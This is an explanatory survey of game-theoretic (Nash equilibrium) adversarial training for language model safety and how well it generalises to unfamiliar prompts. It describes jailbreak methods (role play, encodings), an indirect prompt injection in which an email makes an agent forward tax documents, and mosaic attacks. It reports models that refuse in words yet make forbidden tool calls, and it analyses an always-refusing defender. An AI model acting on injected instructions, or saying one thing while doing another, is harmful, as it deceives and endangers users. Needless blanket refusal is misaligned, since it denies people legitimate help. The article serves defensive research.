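# Nash equilibrium training of language model safety and robustness to unfamiliar prompts

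## Attackers, defenders and prompts outside the training data

Nash equilibrium training teaches a language model to handle harmful requests through a game between two players. The attacker is a model that writes prompts intended to make the defender fail, and the defender is the model whose safety behaviour the developers want to improve. A judge, usually another model, scores each exchange, and both players learn from the scores. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Researchers have proved, under certain assumptions, that a defender at such an equilibrium is safe. This does not establish that real training protects a model against prompts unlike those in the game. Such protection matters in practice because the public will send a released model prompts its developers did not anticipate.

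### Safety training, jailbreaks and prompt injection

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, using ratings of its answers from people or other AI systems. Safety training is the part of this later training that deals with harm. It shapes the model's safety policy, the rule that gives a probability to each possible response for each prompt. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around that policy. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it as submitting a modified version of a forbidden request to get an on-topic answer to the original. Common modifications include role play and hypothetical scenarios, which change the form of the prompt but keep its harmful intent.

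Prompt injection targets models that act for somebody, such as an assistant that reads email or browses the web. The attacker plants instructions in material the model will process, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical malicious email that gets an agent to forward tax documents to a stranger when the user only wanted a summary of unread messages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* distinguishes this kind of attack, called indirect injection, from direct injection, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. The usual measure for both jailbreaks and injections is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts or attack attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants.

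In adversarial training, developers repeatedly look for prompts that make the current model fail and train the model on them. OpenAI runs a fast version of this loop for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. It trained an automated attacker by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The attacker proposes a prompt injection, receives a simulation of the agent's reaction, and revises the injection over several rounds before making a final attempt. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, giving priority to the attacks that currently work. It had released one such version to all Atlas users by December 2025. OpenAI does not expect the loop to end, and considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

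Much adversarial training proceeds slowly and in separate stages, and its critics think the separation does harm. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, object that an attacker trained on a fixed model learns to exploit flaws that the next repair will remove, while the defender always lags behind new threats. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on the same work, Jaques (2025) described how one team attacks a static model and gives a dataset of attacks to a production team, which makes the model safer on that dataset. The search keeps finding the same few exploits. The proposed remedy is self-play, in which attacker and defender learn at the same time, each training against the other's current version.

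### Why refusals do not carry over

Wei and colleagues called one cause of these failures mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model ends up with abilities that its safety training never touched. A prompt that draws on one of those abilities can get a competent answer with no refusal attached. (They described a second cause as well, competing objectives, where training to follow instructions and continue text fluently pulls against training to refuse.)

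"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) reports tests of 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are now several generations old. The tests used 32 harmful prompts based on the developers' own safety testing. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one prompt and Claude to none. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed on it, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the prompts. Claude even refused a harmless control request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had partly learned what the attack looked like. Other methods did work on Claude. One combination of techniques succeeded on 84% of the prompts, and at least one method worked for each of the 32.

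A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how a new ability can create this mismatch. An attack based on a text encoding almost never worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because the model could not understand the prompt, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and it gave harmful answers 34% of the time. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem, because larger models keep acquiring abilities that safety training then has to cover.

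Language models that refuse a harmful request in chat sometimes act on it when they have software tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts in which the same request appears in three forms: as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools plus more pressing, jailbreak-style wording. The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law, and they used 20 fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was forbidden. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Among the requests each model refused, the share that led to an unsafe call when tools were available, under normal wording, ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made an unsafe call for about 150 of those same requests.

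The 10% figure makes Command R look safer than it is, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and made an unsafe call every time it did. The versions with tools also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. False alarms are too rare to explain the result, though, since the rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) cut the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

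Gupta and colleagues also examined a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusal. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its level in chat reversed 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. The weakened refusal signal seems to be only part of the explanation for the unsafe calls.

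In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that training on more tasks will be enough to make safety generalise. They studied a simple control problem in which each task is a set of numbers and the learner must output the best controller for it. They proved that in many cases the mapping from tasks to best controllers has a higher Lipschitz constant when the controllers must be safe than when safety is ignored. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. When it is high, similar tasks may need very different controllers, so a learner that has seen only some tasks will find it harder to guess the rest. In experiments with a simulated quadcopter and with a Llama 3.2 agent doing customer-management tasks, safe and unsafe teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training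 tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. The theorem is about linear systems and the experiments are about imitation, so neither applies directly to a defender that learns by playing against an attacker. They still make it less likely that poor generalisation is caused only by careless training.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar prompt

A defender can cope with one sort of novelty and fail badly at another, so it matters which sort a test contains.

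The mildest test of robustness to unfamiliar prompts uses new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The model trains on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public collection, each paired with a jailbroken version, and is tested on another 100 from the same collection in the same format. A good score shows that the model did not just memorise its training prompts, but it shows little else. These test prompts are not out-of-distribution, a term for prompts whose source, attack method, harm topic or setting was absent from training.

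A defender may fail against a new attack method even when it has refused the underlying request many times before. Claude v1.3 failed in this way once the attacker stopped using role play. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), safety tuning on three categories of a single family of attacks even made the model more vulnerable to most of the categories left out of training.

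In the reverse case, the disguise is familiar but the harm topic is new. For example, a defender trained on requests about weapons and malware might face one about insurance fraud. This tests whether it has learned something general about harm or only a list of subjects. The shift is hard to study because most defenders start as models with some safety training, which may well have covered topics missing from the game.

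The setting can also change, as it did when Gupta and colleagues added tools, building on Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026). *Mind the GAP* tested six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that every model at least sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call in the same run. There were 219 such cases even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. Models that handle images as well as text have a similar weakness. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports higher refusal failure rates with tools than without them on three benchmarks, in both open and proprietary models. Part of the cause seems to be that the original request has less influence as tool output accumulates, since showing the model the request and image again before its final answer helped somewhat.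 *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that the reasons alignment methods built for chat break down in agents include distribution shift and a tendency to supervise the final reply but not the actions that lead up to it.

These shifts can also occur together. A prompt injection hidden in a web page may use a new attack method in a new setting, and a test that combines the two cannot show which one caused the defender to fail.

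### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the attack success rate on out-of-distribution prompts minus the rate on prompts like those used in training. If attacks succeed 2% of the time on familiar prompts and 30% on unfamiliar ones, the gap is 28 percentage points.

A small gap is easy to mistake for safety. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured something close to it on ten guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts before a chatbot sees them. Young compared their accuracy on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 newly written ones. Three of the ten show what can happen:

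| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Gap in points | Harmful prompts caught in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 82.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49.9% |

Granite-Guardian has the smallest gap of all the guards, but only because its accuracy was already low on familiar prompts. It is wrong on half of the new ones. Qwen3Guard has the largest gap and does even worse on the new prompts, so neither guard is reliable on unfamiliar material.

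The gaps in the last column can also mislead. The public set included hundreds of harmless conversations, which a lenient guard gets right by letting everything through, while nearly all the new prompts were harmful. LlamaGuard caught 21.8% of harmful prompts in the whole test and got 24.8% of the new prompts right, so its 26-point gap mostly reflects the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is too large for the mix to explain. Young wrote the new prompts to get past guards, and there are only 145 of them, so each score is uncertain by about 8 points. A gap is meaningful only if the two sets of prompts differ in little besides the factor being studied, and it is best read alongside both success rates.

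A low attack success rate can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten tries and 63% for a hundred.

Repeated attack attempts are seldom independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The success rate rises more slowly when some targets are much harder than others. Suppose one target in ten gives way on 10% of attempts and the other nine never do. A single attempt succeeds 1% of the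 time on average, but a hundred attempts will break only about 10% of the targets. Attackers who learn from their failures make the success rate rise faster.

Attack success also depends on the setting, so testing a model in one environment can miss weaknesses in another. VentureBeat, drawing on Anthropic's February 2026 figures for the later Claude Opus 4.6, reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

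### A game with two attacks

A small example shows what an equilibrium is and what it leaves out. Suppose an attacker has two styles of attack, A and B, and a defender has two ways of responding. The table gives the probability that each attack succeeds against each response.

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attack B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The attacker tries to maximize this number and the defender tries to minimize it. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

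If each player picks one option at a time, they never settle. The attacker prefers B against defence 1, so the defender switches to defence 2. The attacker then switches to A, the defender returns to defence 1, and the cycle repeats. The loop of attack and repair works the same way, with each repair reopening an old vulnerability.

The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the defender uses defence 1 with probability p, attack A succeeds with probability 0.1p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.4p, and attack B with probability 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The attacker will pick whichever attack is more likely to succeed, so the defender does best by making the two probabilities equal. Setting 0.5 − 0.4p = 0.2 + 0.4p gives p = 0.375, and both attacks then succeed with probability 0.35.

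The same calculation works for the attacker. If it uses A with probability q, it succeeds with probability 0.6 − 0.5q against defence 1 and 0.2 + 0.3q against defence 2. These are equal when q = 0.5, and the result is again 0.35. Neither player can gain by changing alone, because both of its options give the same result against the other's mixture. The pair of mixtures is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and 0.35 is the value of the game. Mixing protects the defender better than either defence alone, since the attacker could succeed with probability 0.6 against defence 1 and 0.5 against defence 2.

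However, more than a third of attacks still get through, so the defender is not safe. At an equilibrium, each side is only doing the best it can with the options it has. The theorems that guarantee safety need further assumptions, such as that the defender always has a safe reply available.

If we add a third style of attack, C, which succeeds with probability 0.9 against either defence, an attacker who knows C will use it every time. The success rate then jumps from 0.35 to 0.9, a generalisation gap of 55 percentage points. The old equilibrium was a correct solution to the old game, but that game didn't include C. Changing the mixture doesn't help, because both defences are equally bad against C, so the defender needs a new defence that it had no reason to learn in training. If the attacker in training never found C, the training results would have given no warning, because both players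 would have stopped improving, as they should at an equilibrium.

Jaques expects the attacker to find attack C eventually, reasoning that each time the defender learns to stop one attack, the attacker has to look for another, until it has covered the whole space of attacks. The defender might also learn something from stopping A and B that works on C, although experience with tools and new attack methods is not encouraging. If neither happens, a defender can be at equilibrium and still fail nine times out of ten against the next person who tries something new. How much does playing to equilibrium teach a defender about attacks its opponent never tried?

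## What the equilibrium theorems prove

A defender at a Nash equilibrium has to withstand every prompt the attacker could send, including those it never sends. If some untried prompt would break the defender, the attacker could gain by switching to it, so the two would not be at an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues base their safety theorem on this argument. Other researchers have changed how the game scores responses, or placed extra requirements on the defender for prompts that the attacker gains nothing by sending.

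### The theorem behind Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues proved their theorem for an idealised version of Self-RedTeam, their self-play training method. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender responds, and a judge scores the exchange between −1 and 1. The defender is rewarded for a high score and the attacker for a low one, so the game is zero-sum. An unsafe response scores −1. A safe response scores at least 0, and more if it is useful. A refusal scores 0 whatever the prompt, because it is safe but unhelpful.

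Under these rules, if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe according to the judge.

The proof uses the definition of an equilibrium, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as a pair of inequalities. Let V(A, D) be the average score when the attacker plays strategy A and the defender plays strategy D. The pair (A\*, D\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every other A and D,

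V(A\*, D) ≤ V(A\*, D\*) ≤ V(A, D\*).

The left half means that the defender cannot raise the score by changing its strategy alone, and the right half means that the attacker cannot lower it. The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose the theorem is false. Then at some equilibrium there is a prompt, x₀, to which the defender gives an unsafe response.
2. Consider an attacker who sends x₀ every time. Against D\*, this attacker gets a score of −1.
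3. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, by the right half of the definition. So V(A\*, D\*) is at most −1.
4. Now consider a defender who refuses everything. It scores 0 against any attacker, including A\*.
5. Since 0 is more than −1, the equilibrium defender would gain by refusing everything. That contradicts the left half of the definition, so x₀ cannot exist.

This works even if the attacker never sends x₀, as long as it is free to. It also requires the refusal, a reply that is safe against anything the attacker sends. The game with two attacks in the previous section had no such reply, which is why 35% of attacks succeeded at its equilibrium. If the defender could also refuse, and refusing stopped both attacks, the value of that game would fall to 0.

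Liu and colleagues explain in an appendix that the theorem describes a property of equilibria and does not show that training reaches one. The theorem also leaves out two rewards used in their training. Both players are rewarded for keeping their private reasoning in the required format, and the attacker is rewarded for preserving the intent of its seed prompt, the plain request that it rewrites. Including these rewards in the payoff would mean the game was no longer zero-sum, so Liu and colleagues treat them as constraints instead. Attackers must keep to the format and still be able to write benign prompts, while defenders must keep to the format and not refuse benign requests. Training cannot enforce these constraints exactly, so it penalises violations. As the penalty grows without limit, the game with penalties approaches the game with constraints, and for a large but finite penalty the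 error stays bounded.

The theorem's proof does not carry over unchanged to the game with constraints, although the appendix says the theorem applies "verbatim". The proof relies on an attacker who sends only x₀ and a defender who refuses everything, and the constraints rule out both. The argument can be repaired for a harmful x₀ if the defender can tell harmful prompts from benign ones. In the repaired version, the attacker sends x₀ only when its seed is harmful, and the defender refuses only harmful prompts and answers the rest as before, which leads to the same contradiction. The resulting guarantee is narrower because it covers only the attackers that the constraints permit.

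### Safe on average, or safe every time

A language model's responses are sampled at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. In the proof above, the defender has a single response to each prompt. If responses vary, an attacker who always sends x₀ gets the average score of the responses to x₀, which may be well above −1 even when some of those responses are unsafe.

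At equilibrium, the guarantee is only that every prompt has an average score of at least 0. The defender can guarantee 0 by refusing, so the value of the game is at least 0, and if any prompt had an average score below that value, the attacker would switch to it. An individual response can still be unsafe if better responses to the same prompt keep the average at or above 0.

Suppose there are only two prompts. Prompt m is plainly malicious, and no response to it scores higher than a refusal, which scores 0. Prompt x touches on a delicate subject but has a useful, safe answer worth 1. The defender always refuses m. It answers x usefully with probability 0.7 and unsafely, for a score of −1, with probability 0.3, so its average score on x is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The attacker always sends m, so the score is always 0.

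The pair is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing alone. If the attacker switched to x, the score would rise from 0 to 0.4, which is worse for the attacker. The defender cannot improve on 0 against m, and changing its response to x makes no difference because the attacker never sends x. However, three in ten people who send x will get an unsafe response.

The defender could be unsafe more often than three times in ten. If useful answers to a prompt score u and the defender is unsafe with probability p, its average score is (1 − p)u − p, which is at least 0 as long as p is no more than u/(1 + u). The defender can therefore be unsafe half the time when u is 1, but never when u is 0. So the weakness affects only prompts to which a safe answer can earn more than a refusal. The game in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025)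 avoids this weakness by giving the defender −1 for a jailbreak and 0 for any other outcome, so no good answer can offset a bad one. However, this also means the defender earns nothing for being useful.

The fault at x persists only because the attacker never sends x. If the attacker sent it even occasionally, the defender would gain by giving the useful answer every time. Nash equilibrium therefore constrains the defender least on the prompts that the attacker doesn't send, which are the ones that matter for robustness to unfamiliar prompts.

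Wen, He and colleagues (2026) removed this case in *MAGIC* by using a stricter kind of equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender must respond as well as possible to each prompt, even those the attacker never sends, and the attacker chooses the best prompts it can against that defender. They proved that if every prompt has some refusal or other fallback scoring at least 0, then every response the defender gives with positive probability also scores at least 0.

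The proof considers each prompt separately. Let M be the highest score that any response to the prompt can get (some response gets this score if the set of responses is finite). The fallback scores at least 0, so M is at least 0. A defender can average M by always giving a top-scoring response. If it ever gave a response scoring less than M, its average would fall below M, so its policy would not be optimal. Every response an optimal defender gives therefore scores M, which is at least 0, and is safe.

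For prompt x, M is 1, so a defender that averages 0.4 on it is not playing its best. Its mixture of useful and unsafe answers is therefore not part of any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Wen and colleagues point out that this makes their guarantee stronger than Self-RedTeam's, which holds only on average.

The theorem from Wen and colleagues is stronger because it assumes more. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender by definition gives a best response to every possible prompt. The theorem adds only that a best response is safe whenever a safe response exists, and the attacker plays no part in the proof. Because the definition includes good behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, the theorem cannot show how a defender would acquire it. Wen and colleagues regard an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium as generally out of reach for large language models, and they train the attacker and defender in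 turns to approximate one.

### Why the best defender need not depend on the attacker

Some games between attackers and defenders are not zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) objects that in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. In the paper's game, AdvGame, the attacker rewrites a harmful or benign seed prompt and earns a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. A KL penalty also discourages both players from moving away from their starting versions.

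Paulus and colleagues show that this game has an equilibrium without using the minimax theorem, which guarantees that a finite zero-sum game has a value but does not cover this game. They treat the defender's policy as a table with a separate entry for each prompt, where each entry can be any probability distribution over responses. The defender's total reward is then a weighted sum with one term for each prompt, and the attacker controls only the weights. Changing one entry affects only one term, so the best entry for a prompt is the same whether the attacker sends that prompt often or rarely.

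The KL penalty makes each term strongly concave, so each has a single peak. There is therefore exactly one best defender, and it does not depend on the attacker. With that defender fixed, the same reasoning gives exactly one best attacker for each seed. Together they form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Strictly, this doesn't cover prompts with a weight of zero, because the defender's responses to them don't affect its reward. An attacker penalized for moving away from its starting version keeps some probability, however small, on every prompt that version could have written, unless the prompt strays from the meaning of the seed. AdvGame's equilibrium therefore has few zero-weight prompts like x.

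More seriously, the entries in this table depend on the seed and on whether it was harmful, as well as on the prompt. The defender that Paulus and colleagues train sees only the prompt and, as they note, has to infer the rest. Suppose the attacker can produce the same prompt from a harmful seed and from a benign one. Ignoring the penalty, say a full answer scores 1 if the seed was benign and −1 if it was harmful, and declining scores 0. The defender should then answer if fewer than half of the prompt's appearances come from harmful seeds. The attacker controls that proportion, so the best defender for ambiguous requests like these depends on the attacker.

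The argument also has little to do with generalisation. When every prompt has its own entry in the table, learning the right response to one prompt changes nothing for any other. The equilibrium defender handles an unfamiliar prompt well because solving for the equilibrium has, in effect, already set the best entry for it. A neural network instead uses the same weights for all prompts, so whatever it learns about prompts outside training has to come through those weights.

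### What a KL penalty leaves behind

Developers use a KL penalty to stop a model from producing nonsense or losing its other abilities. The penalty also changes what counts as optimal, so a defender can be exactly at equilibrium and still be unsafe.

For each prompt, the defender maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, where β is the weight of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Paulus and colleagues use a well-known solution to this problem, in which the best policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

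Take a prompt with two possible responses, a refusal worth 0 and an unsafe answer worth −1. If the starting model is unsafe with probability p₀ and the trained one with probability p, the defender maximises

−p − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = e^(−1/β) × p₀/(1 − p₀).

Training thus divides the odds of an unsafe answer by e^(1/β). Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the divisor e^10, or about 22,000. If the starting model answers this prompt unsafely 99.9% of the time, the odds start at 999 to 1. Training reduces them to about 0.045, so the defender still answers unsafely 4.3% of the time.

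| Unsafe responses before training | Unsafe responses at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 0.45% |
| 99.9% | 4.3% |
| 99.99% | 31% |
| 99.999% | 82% |

The defender has no reason to go further. Refusing every time would cost it 0.691 in penalty. By staying unsafe 4.3% of the time it loses a little reward and saves slightly more in penalty, for a total loss of 0.686. Somebody who sent the same prompt ten times would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. (Here the attempts really are independent, because each is a fresh draw from the same distribution.)

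With a KL penalty, the remaining risk is greatest on prompts that the starting model almost never refuses. Earlier safety training likely missed these prompts, as it did the encoded requests that GPT-4 could read but had not learned to decline.

How much this matters depends on the weight β and the gap between the two scores. Liu and colleagues used a weight of 0.01, which with the same scores would divide the odds of an unsafe answer by e^100 and leave practically nothing. Doubling the gap has the same effect on the odds as halving β. AdvGame's judge picks the better of two responses instead of assigning fixed scores of 0 and −1, and the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds that it picks one over the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a judge that picks the refusal 73% of the time. If the judge picked it 99% of the time, the gap would be 4.6 and the divisor about e^46, so the unsafe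 answers would all but vanish. If it picked the refusal only 60% of the time, a defender that started out 99.9% unsafe would still be about 95% unsafe at the optimum. Unsafe answers can therefore persist on prompts that are both new to the defender and hard for the judge to decide.

### Refusing everything

A defender that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that such a defender can be at a Nash equilibrium under the payoffs that Liu and colleagues assume. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which a refusal scores 0 and no response scores more. The defender cannot raise its score by answering, and the attacker cannot push a refusing defender below 0, so neither can gain by changing strategy.

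La Malfa and colleagues call the defender at the other extreme an oracle. It gives the best possible response to every prompt, declining the malicious ones safely and helping as much as it can with the rest. An attacker facing an oracle also sends only malicious prompts, because any other prompt would give the defender a positive score. This is also a Nash equilibrium, so developers who know only that training has reached an equilibrium cannot tell which of these defenders they have.

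All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and here both defenders score 0, although La Malfa and colleagues describe the two as the lowest and highest payoffs a defender can have at equilibrium. The defenders are equally safe on every prompt the attacker sends and differ only on the prompts it doesn't send. The always-refusing defender is therefore another example of the weakness at prompt x, but with needless refusals instead of unsafe answers. Subgame-perfect equilibrium also rules it out, because refusing is not the best response to a prompt when a helpful answer would score more than 0.

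The always-refuse equilibrium also depends on the attacker sending almost only malicious prompts. La Malfa and colleagues therefore keep the attacker close to a reference attacker that does this, as measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two attackers give to each prompt. They proved that moving the attacker by some distance changes any fixed defender's score by at most twice that distance. For example, if the attacker switches 5% of its prompts from malicious to benign, the distance is 0.05 and the defender's best possible score can rise by at most 0.1. If helpful answers are worth 1, it would actually rise by 0.05, because the defender could help with the benign prompts and still refuse the others. Even this small gain breaks the equilibrium, so to get an exact one, they add the condition that no defender can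 achieve a positive score against the attacker.

Does the objection apply to Self-RedTeam as Liu and colleagues actually train it? The rewards they use differ from those in the theorem. The defender gains one amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or complying with a benign one, and loses it for doing the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the defender's totals are as follows:

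| Defender's response | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 2 | 0 |
| Complies, with harmless content | 0 | 2 |
| Complies, with harmful content | −2 | 0 |

Always refusing now earns 0 on benign prompts, where a harmless answer would earn 2. The attacker cannot preserve the equilibrium by keeping benign prompts from the defender, because a quarter of the training prompts are benign requests that reach the defender unchanged, and another quarter are benign seeds that the attacker must rewrite without changing their intent. With half the prompts benign, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that responds correctly averages 2. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium of this game for any positive refusal reward.

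These rewards also ensure that in any Nash equilibrium the defender responds correctly to every prompt every time, not just on average, if we leave aside the extra rewards for format and intent. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and gives harmless answers to benign ones scores 2 on every prompt, and no response can score more than 2, so the value of the game is 2. If some prompt averaged below 2, the attacker would switch to it. At equilibrium every prompt therefore averages exactly 2, which is possible only if every response scores 2. Unlike the theorem, this argument doesn't need subgame perfection. In the theorem's version of the game, the attacker stuck to malicious prompts because the defender could score higher on others, so mistakes on the others went unpunished. Here the defender can score 2 on every prompt, so the attacker gains by exploiting a mistake on any of them. Wen and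 colleagues use the same pair of rewards, so much the same argument applies to their game.

So the practical version of Self-RedTeam has a better equilibrium than its theorem guarantees, but it relies heavily on the judge's labels. If the judge mislabels a harmful prompt as benign, the right-hand column applies, and a refusal earns no more than a harmful answer. If the refusal reward were larger than the harm reward, the harmful answer would earn more.

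In *Reflections and Fragments* (October 2026), La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, including Liu and Jaques, proposed a remedy that treats safety and helpfulness separately. Their safety game gives the defender −1 if a conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise, so refusing everything is again optimal but useless. They therefore consider only defenders that never fail, and choose the one that is most helpful in the worst case. With this rule, a developer would not have to decide how many helpful answers make up for a harmful one.

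### When the attacker may send anything

A prompt is out-of-distribution if something about it was absent from training. No prompt is out-of-distribution in the theorems, because the attacker in the proof can switch to any prompt, including one that uses a new attack method or that no model or person has ever written. At equilibrium, no such switch can increase the attacker's reward. If the rewards are those in the table above and the players reach an exact equilibrium, the attack success rate is zero on all prompts, and so is the generalisation gap.

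This is a very strong guarantee, but it is not evidence that safety carries over from some prompts to others. The theorems contain no training set, so they don't distinguish prompts the defender has trained on from prompts it hasn't. They cover unfamiliar prompts by assumption. The Self-RedTeam theorem assumes the attacker would exploit any prompt that made the defender fail, and the MAGIC theorem assumes the defender already has a best response to every prompt. When the Self-RedTeam theorem is applied to a real defender, whether safety generalises becomes a question of whether the attacker could have found the prompts that would make the defender fail.

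Even in theory, the guarantee covers only the prompts that the game allows. AdvGame's attacker has to preserve the meaning of its seed, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks that use unreadable strings of characters. When a prompt departs from its seed, the judge rates any two responses as equally good, so the formula for the best policy returns the starting model's behaviour unchanged. A harmful request on a subject that none of the seeds touch departs from all of them, so the equilibrium offers no more protection than the starting model did.

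Conversations raise a similar problem, because most of these theorems concern a single prompt and a single response. *Reflections and Fragments* studies mosaic attacks, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into parts that each look innocent. The same part might be a reasonable question in one conversation and the last piece of a harmful request in another. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues proved that a defender who sees only the current prompt cannot be both perfectly safe and helpful, because answering would complete the harmful request in one conversation and refusing would be unhelpful in the other. Letting the defender see a fixed number of recent prompts does not solve the problem in general, since the relevant parts may have come earlier.

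One proposal is to give the defender a running record of the conversation, called a watchman, that tracks whether answering now could lead to harm. Under explicit assumptions, a defender with an accurate watchman can avoid every failure and still be of some help. However, an exact watchman may need exponentially many states. A defender at a perfect equilibrium of the one-prompt game has no such record and would not have learned to keep one from that game.

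If the defender can use tools but the judge reads only its written replies, the equilibrium does not constrain the defender's tool calls. A model could then refuse a request in writing and still make the forbidden tool call, as all six models in *Mind the GAP* sometimes did.

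## Why the guarantee may not reach a trained model

The equilibrium theorems assume that both players have already stopped improving and that the attacker could have sent any prompt. In practice, a developer has to work toward that state by adjusting a neural network in small steps, and often a single network plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a fixed list of seed prompts, and the judge makes mistakes. Each of these differences can weaken the defender's guarantee or remove it entirely.

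### Training that never settles

Training can miss a safe equilibrium even in a very simple game. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a defender that sorts examples into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of their features. Each feature averages μ in the first class and −μ in the second, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε. If |μ| ≤ ε, the attacker can cancel or reverse the difference between the classes, and the feature is called non-robust.

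Balcan and colleagues treat adversarial training as a series of alternating best responses. For a feature with μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the rounds go like this:

1. The feature is higher on average in the first class, so the defender gives it a positive weight.
2. The attacker subtracts 0.02 from it in the first class and adds 0.02 in the second. Its average in the first class is now −0.01.
3. The defender retrains on the shifted examples and gives the feature a negative weight.
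4. The attacker reverses its shift, which brings the average in the first class to 0.03.
5. The defender retrains, the weight becomes positive, and the cycle returns to step 2.

If the data contain enough weakly informative features of this kind, the defender keeps relying on them and its weights never converge. Yet the game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same robust classifier. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker shifts each of these features by only 0.01, so that it averages zero in both classes. The features then carry no information, so the defender gives them no weight, and a larger shift would have no effect. An attacker that does as much damage as it can in every round never reaches this equilibrium.

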